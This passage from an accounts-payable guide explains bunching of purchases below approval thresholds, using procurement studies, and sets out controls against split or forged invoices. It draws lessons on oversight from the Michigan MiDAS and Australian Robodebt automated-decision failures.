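
The best measurements of this behaviour come from public purchasing. Economists call it bunching when far more purchases fall just below a threshold than a smooth spread of amounts would produce.

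Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, studied Colombia, where public bodies can use a quick procedure for small purchases below a threshold. They found 49,631 more purchases just below the threshold than they would expect if it didn't exist. This excess made up 86% of all purchases within 5% below the threshold.

Colombia's thresholds rise every January with the minimum wage, by between 3.5% and 23%, so bunching caused by a threshold can be distinguished from a preference for round numbers. Each time the threshold rose, the bunching moved up with it and disappeared from the old level. A company that raises its limit from $500 to $2,000 should therefore expect suspicious invoices to move from $490 to $1,990, where each one costs about four times as much.

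A higher Colombian threshold determines when a public body must hold an open tender. Contracts bunched below it had an average of 3.5 bidders and discounts of 4.6%, compared with 7 bidders and 8.7% for those just above. Buyers can enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it, and 46% of the bunched contracts ended up above the threshold. An invoice system has the same weakness if a supplier can bill $1,900 and then add a $400 "adjustment".

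Chile abolished one of its cutoffs in 2024, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found no bunching at that cutoff afterwards. In *Manipulation of procurement contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) found that new thresholds led to bunching in construction and services, and to a lesser degree in goods.

It is hard to predict who will exploit a limit, so a company shouldn't exempt the departments it trusts most from monitoring. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues) found that the values of Italian public works contracts bunched just below thresholds in administrations under appointed officials, but not in those under elected ones. In Colombia, elected local governments bunched more than appointed national agencies at the small-purchase threshold.

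Bunching doesn't prove that stricter review would be better. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, also found substantial bunching in US federal contracts, but the contracts under more scrutiny performed worse, and the extra rules discouraged some purchases. These studies also cover officials who estimate the value of their own purchases. Suppliers set the amounts on invoices and may not know the limit, so bunching in accounts payable could be much smaller.

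### Making the limit harder to exploit

Suppliers will work out a secret limit if the company always pays invoices below $2,000 sooner than larger ones. Paying every approved invoice on its due date makes the limit harder to infer.

The cap per payee deals with splitting more directly. The software can total each supplier's invoices over 30 days and send further ones to a person once that total is well above the supplier's usual level. It should also add up invoices that quote the same purchase order.

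Staff should randomly check a larger share of the invoices just below the limit. If a supplier splits a bill into ten invoices, the chance that nobody checks any of them is 60% when staff check 5% of invoices, but under 6% when they check 25%. With about 160 invoices a month between $1,800 and $2,000, the higher rate adds 32 reviews, or $256 a month. The alarm chart should count only the ordinary 5% sample, since the extra checks would distort the error rate. The review screen should show the supplier's other recent invoices, because one part of a split invoice looks normal by itself.

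The same measure helps against forgery. If someone submitted one forged invoice just below the limit every working day, the overall error rate would rise far too little to trigger the alarm. A 5% check would select about one of these forgeries a month and a 25% check about five, though the reviewer would still have to recognize them.

Finally, the company can test whether amounts have started to cluster just under the limit. Suppose it received about 80 invoices a month between $1,900 and $2,000 before it raised the limit to $2,000. Chance would rarely move that number by more than 18, so 120 invoices in a month would need an explanation. Comparing the count with the same range before the raise works better than comparing it with the range just above $2,000, because some honest suppliers have always charged $1,999. A single dishonest supplier won't noticeably change the total, so the software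 should also list suppliers whose invoices often fall just under the limit.

### Two systems that kept running after warnings

Michigan and Australia both used software to accuse people of receiving too much in benefits. Both cases show how long a faulty system can keep running when warnings don't automatically stop it, although neither system was modern AI or had a dollar limit of the kind described here.

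They also both treated average income as if it were what a person earned each week. Michigan averaged wages over a quarter, and Australia's scheme averaged income from tax records. If someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining seven, the average over 13 weeks is $500 a week, which makes it look as if the person worked while claiming.

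The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes how Michigan's system, MiDAS, worked. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a person's wages and claims, it sent a questionnaire. If the person didn't reply within 10 or 14 days, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Certain answers led to the same finding, even from people who said the mistake was unintentional. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize tax refunds and wages. One woman received a bill for $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty.

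The system decided cases alone from October 2013 until August 2015. The signs of trouble came earlier:

- A backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016), although it had begun to grow before MiDAS started.
- An official who led the agency's policy unit testified to having recommended against the rules for finding fraud, without success. This is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, which notes that the record doesn't make clear which director received the advice.
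- Staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and the director then had the automatic decisions switched off.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. At that rate, a random check of 20 findings would have included about 17 that the agency later reversed.

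Most of those people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, according to the agency, but hadn't intended fraud. So the reversal rate measures wrong accusations of fraud and is weaker evidence of whether the money was owed. The agency still reversed 44% of the cases in which an investigator had been involved. Staff could apply the same decision rules as the computer, and a reviewer who does that will repeat its mistakes. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reports more than $20.8 million in refunds to nearly 40,000 people.

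Complaints were a poor way to detect errors in Michigan because many people didn't learn of the accusation until the appeal deadline had passed. A company makes a similar mistake when it treats a supplier's silence as proof that a payment was correct.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for longer and did more damage. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of that amount from 381,000 people.

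Public criticism of the Robodebt scheme was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry. The inquiry concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. The government defended the scheme instead of stopping it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews of people's benefits under the scheme before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so 81% of the reviews came after the warnings.

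The inquiry's commissioner found that four outside bodies, including the ombudsman and the tribunal that heard appeals, had not really hindered the scheme either. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems and a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

### What should lower the limit

In both cases, the people who received the warnings could decide they weren't serious enough to act on. A company can avoid this by agreeing in advance on what will lower the limit and having software lower it.

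| Trigger | What happens at once | What the company needs before restoring the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One payment to a thief, or to an account missing from the supplier file | All automatic payments stop, and the bank file waits | The cause, and a check of every payment with the same weakness |
| The alarm score reaches 80 | The limit falls to $500 | A fix, and a new test of invoices between $500 and $2,000 |
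| More than 25 errors in the latest 2,550 random checks | The limit falls to the break-even amount | Six months at or below a 1% error rate |
| An untested model version, or a day without random checks | The limit falls to $500 | A retest, or the missing checks |
| Split invoices or unusual clustering from one supplier | That supplier's invoices go to a person | An explanation supported by documents |

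The response should depend on the type of error. A single misread tax line needs only a correction and a higher score on the chart, whereas one payment to a thief may be the first of many. If the error rate rises slowly, the company can recalculate the limit with the break-even rule. The limit would be about $1,333 at a 1.5% error rate and $1,000 at 2%.

Lowering the limit should be automatic because waiting a day for a meeting costs more than reacting to a false alarm. During a rise to 5%, one extra day at the $2,000 limit costs the company about $3,500, while an unnecessary week at $500 costs about $2,400.

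However, people should decide whether to raise the limit again, with the same evidence and approvals as for the original raise. If the company restores the limit too early, the same fault can start again, while waiting an extra week to restore a limit that was safe all along loses it another $2,400.

The company should also lower the limit without announcing the date. Colombia bans most contracts awarded without competition for four months before presidential elections. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that such contracts rose by 209% in the two weeks before the ban. A notice that invoices above $500 will need review from Monday could similarly bring a rush of $1,900 invoices on Friday.

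Going back to $500 adds about 2,500 reviews a month, and managers without the staff to do them will be tempted to switch off the trigger. The company should rehearse the change once or twice a year by lowering the limit for a day, to confirm that the software applies the lower limit and that the reviewers it would need are available.
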